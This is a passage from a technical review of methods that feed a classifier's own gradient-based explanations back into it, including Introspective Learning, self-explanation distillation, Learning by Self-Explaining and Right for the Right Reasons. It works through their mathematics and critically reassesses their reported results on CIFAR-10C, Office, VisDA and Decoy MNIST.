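For each picture, Reflective-Net explains only the class that its first stage predicts. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, point out that when the pictures in use differ from the training pictures, the first prediction is often wrong, and the explanation then supports the wrong class. Their second stage therefore receives gradients for every possible class. These always include the gradients for the correct class, although nothing marks which class is correct.

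Explaining every class also removes the label leakage found in Reflective-Net. The system treats all classes alike in training and in use, so the choice of which class to explain can't reveal the correct label.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib take their intuition from Kahneman's two systems. They take the word "introspection" from John Locke's distinction between sensing something and reflecting on one's own mental operations. Like Reflective-Net, their system has no trigger, so it reconsiders every picture.

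### Why this class rather than that one?

The tutorial *Inferential Machine Learning* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2025), which still uses the 2022 method as a case study, distinguishes the plain question "Why bullmastiff?" from contrastive questions such as "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?" and from the counterfactual "What if the bullmastiff was not in the image?" The same research group had argued for contrastive questions in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), saying that a plain "why" is so broad that the answer is sometimes irrelevant. Introspective Learning uses contrastive questions because answering a counterfactual one would require altering the picture.

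The running example is a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. Prabhushankar and AlRegib explain that the bird is a spoonbill rather than a flamingo because it lacks an S-shaped neck, and that it is not a crane because cranes have white feathers. They wrote these explanations themselves as illustrations; the network produces gradients instead. They define introspection as the change that a network's weights would undergo if the picture were labeled with a given class, and they measure this change by the gradient of a loss.

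### From the picture to the second answer

1. An ordinary trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed from here on, predicts a class. In the main experiments this is a ResNet with 18, 34, 50 or 101 layers. The two smaller networks have 64 penultimate activations and the two larger ones have 256.
2. The system supposes that some class is the correct label, computes the loss, and takes its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. For ResNet-18 and ten classes, this gradient has 64 × 10 = 640 numbers.
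3. Doing this for every class would take ten backward passes. The system runs a single pass instead, with a target that has a one in every position, as if all ten labels were correct at once. The tutorial by AlRegib and Prabhushankar calls this target a "confounding label".
4. The system flattens the resulting gradient into a list and scales it to lie between −1 and 1. These numbers are the introspective features.
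5. A small network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units classifies the picture from the 640 features. It never receives the picture itself.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib train the small network on features extracted from the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. They make 200 passes through these features, using the correct labels. The network has about 223,000 weights, and none of the training pictures are corrupted.

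### What a last-layer gradient contains

The last layer is simple enough that one can work out its gradient by hand. Write $h$ for the list of penultimate activations and $W_{jk}$ for the weight that connects activation $k$ to class $j$. The logit of class $j$ is $y_j = \sum_k W_{jk} h_k$, plus a constant that doesn't matter here. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_{jk}} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial W_{jk}} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial y_j}\, h_k$$

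If $J$ is the cross-entropy loss with class $I$ as the supposed label, then $J = -y_I + \log\sum_j e^{y_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $y_j$ is the probability $p_j$, minus one if $j$ is the supposed label. The whole gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_W J = (p - e_I)\, h^{\mathsf T}$$

where $e_I$ is a list with a one in position $I$ and zeros elsewhere. Each row of this matrix is a copy of $h$ multiplied by a single number.

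Suppose a network has two activations, $h = (1, 2)$, and predicts class 1 from three classes with probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. The question "why class 1 rather than class 2?" corresponds to $I = 2$. Then $p - e_2 = (0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$, and the three rows of the gradient are (0.7, 1.4), (−0.8, −1.6) and (0.1, 0.2). Asking about class 3 instead moves the subtracted 1 to the third position, which gives the rows (0.7, 1.4), (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.9, −1.8). The two gradients differ only in which row has $h$ subtracted.

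So the gradient for "rather than flamingo" and the gradient for "rather than crane" hold the same facts about the picture in a different arrangement. Nothing in either refers to necks or feathers, beyond what $h$ already records. (The contrastive heatmaps that accompany the method do vary with the class, since they carry the gradient further back, through the weights of each class.)

The formula is well known in other parts of machine learning. *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) derives it for choosing which training examples to keep, and notes that these gradients take essentially no more computation than a forward pass, because one only has to store $h$ during that pass. The reflection in Introspective Learning therefore needs no backward pass. It consists of one multiplication and a small extra network, so it is doubtful that it is a slow process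 different in kind from the fast one.

### Combining the questions

In the example, the gradients for all three supposed labels sum to a matrix with rows (1.1, 2.2), (−0.4, −0.8) and (−0.7, −1.4). With $N$ classes, the sum is $(Np - \mathbf{1})h^{\mathsf T}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Prabhushankar and AlRegib's Theorem 1 states that a single pass with the all-ones target is equivalent to the $N$ separate passes, and their proof shows that the gradient from the single pass equals this sum. The proof assumes a "well-trained" network and approximates the exponential function, but neither is necessary for cross-entropy. The loss against a target $q$ is $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$, which is linear in $q$, so the gradient for a sum of targets is exactly the sum of the gradients.

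Their Lemma 1 states that in a well-trained network, the gradient for a supposed label is zero except in two rows, those of the supposed label and the predicted class. The chain rule shows that this is approximately true when the network gives the other classes almost no probability. If the probabilities are (0.99, 0.006, 0.004) and the supposed label is class 2, the multipliers are 0.99, −0.994 and 0.004, so the third row practically vanishes. In their demonstration, a network with over 99% accuracy on handwritten digits receives a picture of a 5, and the gradients show a positive row for 5 and a negative row for whichever digit is the supposed label. They acknowledge that the pattern is messier on CIFAR-10. It is probably messier still on badly blurred photographs, where the first stage is likely to be less confident, and those are the pictures on which the method should help.

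The proof is shaky. It replaces $e^y$ with $1 + y + y^2/2$, which is accurate only for small $y$, while assuming that the predicted logit is large. For a logit of 10, $e^y$ is about 22,026, but the approximation gives 61. The proof also treats the predicted logit as a constant in one term and then differentiates it in the next. The final formula identifies the right two rows, but it gives the predicted row a multiplier of $1/(2 + y)$, or about 0.08 for a logit of 10, when the exact value is close to 1. The lemma also claims that the gradients are orthogonal, which holds only for the parts in each class's own row. The full gradients for two wrong classes share the predicted row, and in a fully confident network the angle between them is 60 degrees.

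Prabhushankar and AlRegib base an argument for robustness on this orthogonality. To change the first answer, noise has to disrupt only one relation, the one between the predicted logit and the next-highest logit. To change the second answer, they argue, it has to disrupt $N$ such relations. This argument would be persuasive if the relations were independent, but they all come from the same 64 activations, so disturbing those activations shifts all the relations together.

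### The loss used in the experiments

The experiments mostly use squared error instead of cross-entropy. The target for every class is a number $M$, the average of the highest logit over the training pictures, so that the system supposes each label as confidently as it normally predicts one. Leaving out a constant factor, which the later scaling removes, the gradient is

$$\nabla_W J = (y - M\mathbf{1})\, h^{\mathsf T}$$

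With logits of 3, 1 and 0, $M = 4$ and $h = (1, 2)$ as before, the multipliers are −1, −3 and −4, and the rows are (−1, −2), (−3, −6) and (−4, −8).

Theorem 1 does not hold for this loss. Three separate passes, each with $M$ in one position and zeros in the others, add up to $(3y - M\mathbf{1})h^{\mathsf T}$. Its rows are (5, 10), (−1, −2) and (−4, −8), and no rescaling turns them into the rows above. In practice the difference hardly matters. Over five training runs on corrupted pictures, ResNet-18 averaged 71.57% with the shortcut and 71.43% without it, and the runs varied by about 0.1 points.

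### Nothing that the activations lack

In both formulas, the right-hand side depends on the picture only through $h$. The logits are $h$ multiplied by fixed weights, the probabilities are a fixed function of the logits, and $M$ is a constant. Two pictures with the same penultimate activations therefore always get the same introspective features. The features give the second stage no information about the picture that wasn't already in the input to the first stage's last layer.

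Asking more questions would not change this. Prabhushankar and AlRegib mention that one could ask "why P, rather than Q1 and Q2?" and so on, for every combination of classes. With cross-entropy, the gradient for each question is still $h$ multiplied by a list made from $p$ and the target.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib partly agree. They write that "no external intervention or new information" informs the reflection stage, and they warn that the second stage will reinforce any bias in the first. But they also claim that the gradients add new information on unfamiliar pictures. In their account, the gradient terms for all classes except the predicted one tend to zero on a familiar picture, so the second stage gets nothing new. On an unfamiliar picture, those other terms become informative. The formula for squared error gives nearly the opposite result. On a familiar picture the predicted logit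 is close to $M$, so the row for the predicted class shrinks and the rows for the other classes are large. The gradients contain no information that the activations lacked, so the results on unfamiliar pictures must have another explanation.

### Whether the new form helps

A defender of the method can reasonably reply that the form of the features matters even if their content doesn't. Under squared error, the gradient multiplies logits by activations, so a linear layer that receives it can compute quadratic functions of $h$, which a linear layer on $h$ itself cannot.

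Prabhushankar and AlRegib ran several comparisons using ResNet-18 and corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. The first stage alone scores 67.89%.

| Final classifier | From activations | From gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer, retrained | 67.86% | 71.0% |
| Three layers | 63.61% and 64.78% (two sizes) | 71.4% |
| About 6,300 weights | 66.85% (four layers) | 71.0% (one layer) |
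| Ten nearest neighbours | 66.31% | 68.76% |

Using the gradients gives the highest accuracy in every row. With VGG-16 as the first stage, gradients raise accuracy from 68.96% to 73.79%, while widening the network's own final layers lowers it to 62.43%. These runs are good evidence that the gain doesn't come merely from extra weights or a second round of training, the two explanations that cast the most doubt on the Reflective-Net results.

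These results don't establish that gradients are a better input than activations. A three-layer network on the activations could learn the same quadratic functions, yet it did worse than a linear layer. This suggests a problem with how the networks were trained, so the comparison between the two columns may not be fair.

Scaling is one possible difference. Prabhushankar and AlRegib report scaling the gradients to between −1 and 1 but mention no such step for the activations. Readers could not check this in the code as of November 2025, when the official code page described only the heatmap programs as released and listed the introspective features as "coming soon".

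Weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero, may also affect the comparison. The second stage used ten times as much of it as the first (0.005 against 0.0005). The comparison networks were trained "in the same manner", which doesn't make clear which value they used. A four-layer network on the gradients scored 66.1% with the heavier penalty and above 70% with the lighter one, a difference as large as the entire gain from the method. The networks on activations might also have scored higher with the lighter penalty.

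One of the nine loss functions the paper compares is the absolute difference between each logit and $M$. The slope of an absolute difference is always +1 or −1, however large the difference, so every row of this gradient is $h$ or $-h$. Nearly all logits lie below $M$, so nearly every row is $-h$. The usual exception is the row of the predicted class, which is $h$ when the first stage is more confident than average. The second stage therefore receives ten copies of the activations, with signs that sometimes mark the predicted class. It still scores 70.72%, a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the full method. A three-layer network that received the activations once scored 64.78% at best.

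Contrastive questions seem unlikely to explain those 2.8 points, but copying an input might, because it changes how a network trains. If the network splits one weight equally among ten copies, the penalty, which depends on the squares of the weights, falls to a tenth. In the first layer, ten copies under the heavier penalty are therefore roughly equivalent to one copy under the lighter penalty. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test by giving the second stage scaled activations and tuning the weight decay separately for each kind of input.

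The nearest-neighbour result is the best evidence for the gradient form because weight decay plays no part in it. The classifier has no training step and labels a picture by looking up the ten training pictures with the most similar features. When the features are gradients, the similarity of two pictures (measured by the inner product) is the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of their output errors. *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) uses this fact to compare gradients without computing them. Two pictures therefore count as close only if they have both similar activations and similar output errors in the first stage. This could well be a better measure of similarity, and it gains 2.45 points, although unequal scaling could also have affected which neighbours were nearest.

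### Accuracy and calibration on corrupted pictures

The main test set is CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and changes of brightness, to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures at five levels of severity, for a total of 950,000 pictures. The second stage raises ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.89% to 71.4%, or about 33,000 more correct answers, and ResNet-50's from 71.8% to 75.2%. A ResNet-18 with the second stage almost matches a ResNet-50 without it. The spread over five runs is 0.2 points or less, so chance doesn't explain the gain.

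Gains are larger at the more severe levels, and they exceed five points for seven of the 19 corruptions. The method does well on blur and poorly on changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this difference to their use of the last layer, since earlier layers have already filtered out low-level properties of the picture. Their explanation fits the formula, because a second stage that receives only a function of $h$ can't recover information lost in computing $h$.

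The second stage brings no gain on clean test pictures. ResNet-18 scores 91.02% alone and 90.93% with the second stage, and the other three networks also change by less than 0.1 points. Calibration error averages 0.04 either way. Prabhushankar and AlRegib predicted this, but it is only weak evidence for their theory, because a second stage that had learned to copy the first answer on ordinary pictures would produce the same figures. Such copying is plausible because the second stage, like Reflective-Net's, trains on the same pictures as the first, so few of the first answers it trains on are wrong.

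They did try training the two stages on separate pictures, 40,000 for the first and 10,000 for the second. On clean test pictures, the two-stage accuracy was about the same as with shared training data. They give no results with this split for corrupted pictures, where exposing the second stage to the first stage's real mistakes would matter most.

In another experiment, the researchers saved ResNet-18 at 67 points during its training and fitted a second stage to each. On pictures with Gaussian noise or motion blur, the second stage began to help after about 60 of the 200 training passes. The first stage apparently has to distinguish the classes fairly well before its gradients are useful.

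Calibration improves more than accuracy. On CIFAR-10C, the expected calibration error falls from 0.14 to 0.07 for ResNet-18, from 0.18 to 0.09 for ResNet-34, from 0.13 to 0.06 for ResNet-50 and from 0.16 to 0.10 for ResNet-101. Prabhushankar and AlRegib compare accuracy with the midpoint of each confidence bin instead of the bin's average confidence, so these values may differ slightly from those given by the usual formula. For corrupted brightness and saturation, where accuracy barely changes, the first stage's calibration error grows as the corruption becomes more severe, while the second stage's shrinks. None of these runs uses temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fitted number.

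The worst bin improves less than the average. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin falls from 0.27 to 0.23 for ResNet-18, and from 0.27 to 0.25 for ResNet-50. Someone who relies on the model's confidence in a single prediction could still be badly misled.

### Adding the second stage to stronger networks

Several training methods already make networks more robust to blur and noise, so a user who cares about these would probably not start with a plain ResNet-18. Prabhushankar and AlRegib added their second stage to networks trained with some of these methods, and trained that stage only on clean pictures.

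| First stage | Alone | With second stage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 67.89% | 71.40% | 3.5 |
| Noise filter applied to pictures first | 65.02% | 68.86% | 3.8 |
| Training on adversarial pictures | 68.02% | 70.86% | 2.8 |
| SimCLR-MLP | 72.79% | 73.32% | 0.5 |
| Training with some corrupted pictures | 76.86% | 77.98% | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 89.85% | 89.89% | 0.0 |

AugMix, the strongest of these methods, trains a wider network on images altered by random chains of operations. Adding the second stage barely improves its accuracy but cuts calibration error by 43%.

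SimCLR learns features without labels by training a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture. In the paper's main text, introspection improves on it by three points, from 70.28% to 73.32%. But the 70.28% comes from looking up similar pictures in a store of features, while the two-stage system includes a classifier trained with labels. The appendix gives a fairer comparison, in which both systems use a classifier trained with labels on SimCLR's features (SimCLR-MLP). The gain is then 0.53 points for ResNet-18, 0.52 for ResNet-34, 0.91 for ResNet-50 and 0.87 for ResNet-101. Prabhushankar and AlRegib themselves call the original comparison unfair, and suggest that features learned without labels may not suit a method that contrasts classes. Another reading is that most of the three points came from training a small network on good features, whether or not they were gradients.

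The second stage can also help decide which unlabelled pictures are worth labelling. Applying five existing selection rules to the second stage's outputs raised average accuracy on noisy pictures by between 0.6 and 1.5 points and made little difference on clean ones. Both systems were still only about 25% accurate on the noisy pictures at that point in training.

### Other cameras and synthetic pictures

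AlRegib and Prabhushankar's tutorial describes introspection as a plug-in that works on any network and task, but the 2022 results on other kinds of shift are more uneven than this description suggests.

The pictures in the Office collection show 31 classes of objects and come from a webcam, a better camera (DSLR) or Amazon's website. Prabhushankar and AlRegib fitted the last layer of a pretrained ResNet to one source and tested it on another. With ResNet-18, accuracy improved for all six pairings, by between 1.8 points (webcam to Amazon) and 12.7 points (DSLR to webcam, from 78% to 90.7%). Among the larger networks, the largest gain was ResNet-101's 13.6 points from Amazon to DSLR, but ResNet-34 gained nothing on that pairing, and ResNet-50's accuracy on webcam to Amazon fell from 33.4% to 30.8%. ResNet-18's gain of 12.7 points came with a training set of only 498 pictures, on which ResNet-50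 and ResNet-101 failed to train. A last layer fitted to so few pictures may be far from the best one available, and training any new classifier on the activations might have improved on it. The paper doesn't test this for Office.

VisDA tests how well a classifier trained on computer-generated pictures recognises real photographs, in 12 classes. Overall accuracy rises from 38.1% to 43.58%, but seven classes improve and five get worse. Horses go from 43.3% to 73.5% and cars from 54.8% to 79.9%, while motorbikes drop from 72.7% to 46.6%, buses from 38.1% to 19.6%, trains from 87.2% to 73.6% and knives from 4.2% to 2.7%. The second stage would therefore do harm in an application where buses matter more than horses. Some of the improvement may come from the second stage favouring different labels, for instance by answering "car" more often for anything with wheels. Checking this would require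 the counts of each kind of mistake.

### Uncertainty on rotated pictures

A further experiment rotates every CIFAR-10 test picture to 16 angles and compares the two-stage ResNet-18 with other ways of estimating uncertainty, using two measures of the predicted probabilities. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so higher is better. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the target values, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

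The two-stage system has a log-likelihood of −2.97 and a Brier score of 0.89. An ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks, scores −2.03 and 0.71 and is slightly more accurate, at 47% against 45%. Three Bayesian methods, which average over many versions of a network's weights, range from −1.87 to −2.81 in log-likelihood and from 0.74 to 0.85 in Brier score. The two-stage system is worse than all three on both measures, although Prabhushankar and AlRegib describe it as comparable to them on uncertainty. It is more accurate than the Bayesian methods, and it needs one network and one pass. It also clearly beats TENT, which adapts the network to the test pictures and scores −15.54 and 1.36.

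A system that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% for every picture would have a log-likelihood of −2.30 and a Brier score of 0.90. The two-stage system is right 45% of the time, but it is confidently wrong so often that its probabilities score about the same as this uniform guess on one measure and worse on the other. The improved calibration on blur and noise evidently doesn't extend to rotation. The published comparison leaves out the plain ResNet-18, so it can't show whether the second stage made the probabilities better or worse.

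### Many classes

The single backward pass keeps computing time constant as classes are added, but the list of features still grows with the number of classes. Prabhushankar and AlRegib call this the method's main limitation and describe the flattened list as "prohibitive" for datasets with many classes.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method uses 640 features per picture. A standard ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has 2,048 penultimate activations, so its last-layer gradient has 2,048,000 numbers. Storing these for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures at four bytes each would take about ten terabytes. If the second stage had 300 units in its first hidden layer, as it does for CIFAR-10, that layer would have 614 million weights, compared with about 25 million in all of ResNet-50.

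Prabhushankar and AlRegib leave combining the gradients without flattening them to future work. The chain rule partly solves this problem. Each gradient matrix is the product of a list of 2,048 activations and a list of 1,000 output errors, so 3,048 numbers are enough to rebuild it exactly. A second stage could take these two lists as input, which would make it an ordinary small network on the first stage's activations and outputs. The 2022 experiments don't include such a network as a control.

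## Using explanations as a training signal only

Reflective-Net and Introspective Learning run their second stage on every new picture. Several other methods compute explanations only during training. The trained network then answers in a single forward pass, like an ordinary classifier. It has no slow process, so any benefit from reflection has to be in its weights already.

A method that uses explanations only during training can explain the correct class because training pictures come with correct labels. It therefore avoids the later need for an oracle, which limits Reflective-Net.

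The methods differ most in where their information comes from. A person who marks part of a picture as irrelevant can add a fact that the training data lacks, whereas a network's own explanations can at best help it make better use of the data it has.

### Distilling a network's own explanations

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the output probabilities of a stronger one, the teacher. The label on a picture of a truck is only "truck", while a teacher might give 0.90 to "truck", 0.08 to "automobile" and 0.02 to "cat". Gu, Wu and Tresp first examined why this helps in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020). On CIFAR-10, a student with eight convolutional layers scored 86.86% with ordinary labels and 88.48% with a teacher. When they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes, the student still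 scored 87.73%. About half of the gain therefore came from giving the wrong classes some probability, and the rest from giving more to the classes that resemble the correct one.

Gu and colleagues then replaced the teacher with the network's own Grad-CAM heatmaps. Despite the shared name, their method works differently from Prabhushankar and AlRegib's Introspective Learning:

1. They train the network on ordinary labels for a while, because the explanations of an untrained network are almost random.
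2. In each later pass through the data, they compute a heatmap for every class on every training picture.
3. They measure how similar each wrong class's heatmap is to the correct class's heatmap, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers.
4. They build a new target that gives the correct class a fixed share $\alpha = 0.9$ and divides the rest among the wrong classes according to similarity.
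5. They train the same network on this target, with a small extra loss for the ordinary label.

Write $e^k$ for the heatmap of class $k$ and $t$ for the correct class. The target for a wrong class $k$ is

$$q^k = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\cos(e^k, e^t) + 1}{\sum_{m \neq t}\left(\cos(e^m, e^t) + 1\right)}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy against $q$ plus 0.1 times the cross-entropy against the label. If the picture shows a truck, and the cosine is 0.6 for "automobile" and 0 for "cat", the target for "truck" is 0.900. The other two classes share the remaining 0.1 in the ratio 1.6 to 1, so their targets are 0.062 for "automobile" and 0.038 for "cat".

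This formula keeps the differences between the wrong classes' targets small. If the heatmaps go through Grad-CAM's usual ReLU, they have no negative values, so every cosine lies between 0 and 1 and no wrong class can receive more than twice as much as another. With ten classes, the targets for wrong classes then lie between about 0.006 and 0.02. Label smoothing, a common technique that treats all wrong classes alike, would give each of them 0.011.

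Gu and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Training method | ResNet-14 | ResNet-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 90.26% | 87.95% |
| Label smoothing | 90.52% | 88.14% |
| Ordinary distillation from a ResNet-26 | 91.14% | 88.07% |
| Best of four other teacher-based methods | 91.42% | 88.52% |
| Self-explanation with shuffled targets | 90.91% | 88.22% |
| Self-explanation | 91.21% | 88.70% |

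Self-explanation beats ordinary distillation by 0.07 points with ResNet-14, which is within the variation between runs, and by 0.63 points with ResNet-8. Distillation barely helped ResNet-8, so it was an easy baseline to beat. Self-explanation is still useful because it matches distillation without requiring a trained teacher.

The shuffled targets act much like a noise control, since they lack only the information about which classes look alike. They account for 0.65 of the 0.95 points gained with ResNet-14 and 0.27 of the 0.75 points gained with ResNet-8. The content of the explanations therefore adds roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points, about as much as Reflective-Net's average gain over noise. Gu and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher with explanation methods that distinguish better between classes, and highest with Grad-CAM, which fits their account.

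### Training the explanations themselves

Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, took their idea from psychological studies in which people learn better when they explain material to themselves. They use two models, a learner and an internal critic, and keep only the learner for use on new pictures. Training has four steps:

1. **Fit.** The learner trains on the ordinary task.
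2. **Explain.** The system computes explanations of the learner's decisions on a set of training pictures.
3. **Reflect.** The critic tries to do the same task from the explanations, and its success measures how useful they are.
4. **Revise.** The learner trains on the ordinary task and the critic's feedback together.

The last three steps can repeat. In the version for convolutional networks, the explanation multiplies each pixel by the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to that pixel:

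$$e = x \odot \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct class and $f_y$ the learner's score for that class. The critic, a new network with the same design as the learner, trains for one pass on predicting the class from $e$. With $g$ for the critic, the learner's loss in the Revise step is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(g(e), y)$$

where CE is cross-entropy. Stammer and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100 or more, so that the learner cannot lower the loss mainly by improving its ordinary predictions. After the last round, they train the learner on the task once more while keeping its explanations close to what they have become.

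The critic scores how easily a classifier can recognise the class from the explanation, which allows label leakage. Because the system always explains the correct class, the learner can score well by giving each class a distinctive gradient pattern, even if the pattern contains little information about the picture. Multiplying the gradient by the picture limits this somewhat, since a pixel with value zero always gets an explanation value of zero.

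Another version uses logical rules. Its learner converts a picture into a table of objects and attributes, such as "cube" and "green", and predicts the class from it. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the actual one, identify the entries that matter to the prediction. The system combines these entries into candidate rules, such as "pictures of class 1 contain a green cube". The critic, a reasoning program, estimates the probability that each rule holds in pictures of the class and subtracts the probability that it holds in other pictures, so a rule with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.7. The learner is then trained to rely on the entries in the best rule for each class. It is harder to score well with an empty code here, because the critic checks the rule against the pictures. But the system starts with more than pictures and class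 labels, because the learner's encoder has already been trained to recognise a chosen list of attributes.

Stammer and colleagues also tried a model that answers questions about pictures and explains its answers in words rather than gradients. Its critic is a pretrained language model, which brings in outside knowledge. In a single run, accuracy was 85.73%, compared with 85.05% for ordinary fine-tuning.

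### Accuracy and misleading cues

The gains from Learning by Self-Explaining vary with the task and the amount of training data. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to ordinary training, in percentage points. The convolutional version was trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and chest X-rays (ChestMNIST). The rule-based version was trained on computer-generated scenes (CLEVR-Hans3) and bird photographs (CUB-10).

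| Collection and sizes of training set | Smallest | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 1,200, 3,000, 60,000 | +1.8 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| ChestMNIST: 1,600, 4,000, 78,000 | +2.5 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| CLEVR-Hans3: 180, 450, 9,000 | +3.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| CUB-10: 100, 150, 300 | +0.9 | +5.9 | +3.2 |

The method lowers accuracy on full MNIST, and it lowers accuracy by 2.2 points with only 30 CUB-10 images. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the critic may then pick a bad rule, which the Revise step imposes on the learner.

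They also replaced the critic with one that guesses at random. With 3,000 MNIST pictures, accuracy was 93.06%, compared with 93.83% for ordinary training and 94.31% with the real critic. The real critic's gain over ordinary training evidently depends on its feedback, not just on the extra rounds of training. But the gain is only half a point in this setting, and the spread between runs is nearly as large.

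Other experiments test the effect of misleading cues. Decoy MNIST adds a small grey square to a corner of every digit image. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. An ordinary network scores 63.5% on the test set, and one trained with self-explanation scores 79.0%, although neither the learner nor the critic was trained on images without the misleading cue. On CLEVR-Hans3, where the cue is an attribute of an object, accuracy rises from 86.0% to 90.9%, with a spread of more than four points between runs.

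The Decoy MNIST result is surprising because the square's shade predicts the digit in the critic's data too, so an explanation that highlights the square should score well with the critic. Stammer and colleagues propose that the critic's feedback acts as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages overfitting, and steers the learner towards more distinctive features. They call for a formal study of this effect.

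The method fails on ColorMNIST, where a digit's colour reveals its class in training. A map of important pixels marks the digit whether the network uses its shape or its colour, so the critic cannot favour shape. Accuracy drops from 59.3% to 57.6% when all training pictures have the misleading colours. When pictures with random colours are added, accuracy is 87.2% for the ordinary network, which trains on them directly, and 46.0% for the method, which gives them to the critic.

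### Whether the explanations improve

Stammer and colleagues measure explanation quality in two ways, one of which is how well the explanations separate the classes. To test this, they compare how similar explanations are within a class and between classes, and they fit a linear classifier that predicts the class from the explanation. On MNIST, this classifier's accuracy rises from 12.3% to 99.9%.

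That is hardly surprising after training against a critic that tries to do the same thing. The ChestMNIST result suggests label leakage, because the linear classifier reaches 99.9% accuracy on the explanations while the learner reaches only 63.4% on the test X-rays. An explanation computed without the correct label should not be so much easier to classify than the X-ray.

The other measures concern faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how far performance falls when one removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when one removes the rest, so lower is better. On MNIST, comprehensiveness rises from −1.3 to 16.5 and sufficiency falls from 23.1 to −0.2. Both measures also improve on the other datasets, except that comprehensiveness on CUB-10 stays at about 64.6. These results are better evidence than class separation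 because they depend on how the learner's own answers change. A similar improvement seems possible in language models, since *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training on constructed explanations made self-explanations more faithful in most settings.

### Penalising the gradients that people mark as wrong

In the Decoy MNIST training images, the grey square predicts the digit as well as the digit's own shape does, so nothing in the images or labels identifies the square as a decoy. A person can provide that information by marking the square as irrelevant.

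Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced Decoy MNIST and a way to use such marks. A person provides a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ (a pixel, for example) should not matter for example $n$, and $A_{nd} = 0$ imposes no constraint. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

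The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The last term is weight decay. The middle term penalises the network if a small change to a marked feature would change its log-probabilities. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

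A linear model with two features shows what the penalty does. Let the probability of class 1 be $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, with score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose a person has marked $x_2$ as irrelevant. The sum of the two log-probabilities is $\log p + \log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $(1-p)w_2 - p\,w_2 = (1-2p)w_2$, so each example adds

$$\lambda_1(1-2p)^2w_2^2$$

to the loss. Now suppose that in training both features always equal 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2. In use, $x_1$ stays reliable but $x_2$ becomes random. Three models fit the training data equally well:

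| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Label loss per example | Penalty per example | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.127 | 0.58 λ₁ | 75% |
| (0, 2) | 0.127 | 2.32 λ₁ | 50% |
| (2, 0) | 0.127 | 0 | 100% |

The label loss cannot tell these models apart. Weight decay prefers (1, 1), whose squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4. Only the penalty favours (2, 0), the one model that stays accurate. (The 75% assumes that the first model guesses whenever its two features disagree and its score is zero.)

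The factor $(1-2p)^2$ is zero at $p = 0.5$, so the penalty vanishes on examples where the model gives both classes equal probability. The model can therefore lower the penalty by becoming less confident as well as by shrinking $w_2$. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) gives a simpler form of the penalty that uses the gradient of the model's output directly. For the linear score, this is $\lambda w_2^2$, which is weight decay on the one weight that the person objects to.

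On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers. Without the penalty, it scored 55% on the test set. With the penalty, it matched the 96% that the same design reaches on ordinary MNIST. They also added four measurements of iris flowers to data on breast cancer. The network's accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with the penalty, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

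One cannot choose $\lambda_1$ by checking accuracy on held-out pictures, because those pictures often contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the label loss are similar in size. People don't have to annotate every picture. On a toy problem with two equally good rules, masks on about 5% of the training pictures made the network switch rules, and 50 masks were enough when every training batch included them.

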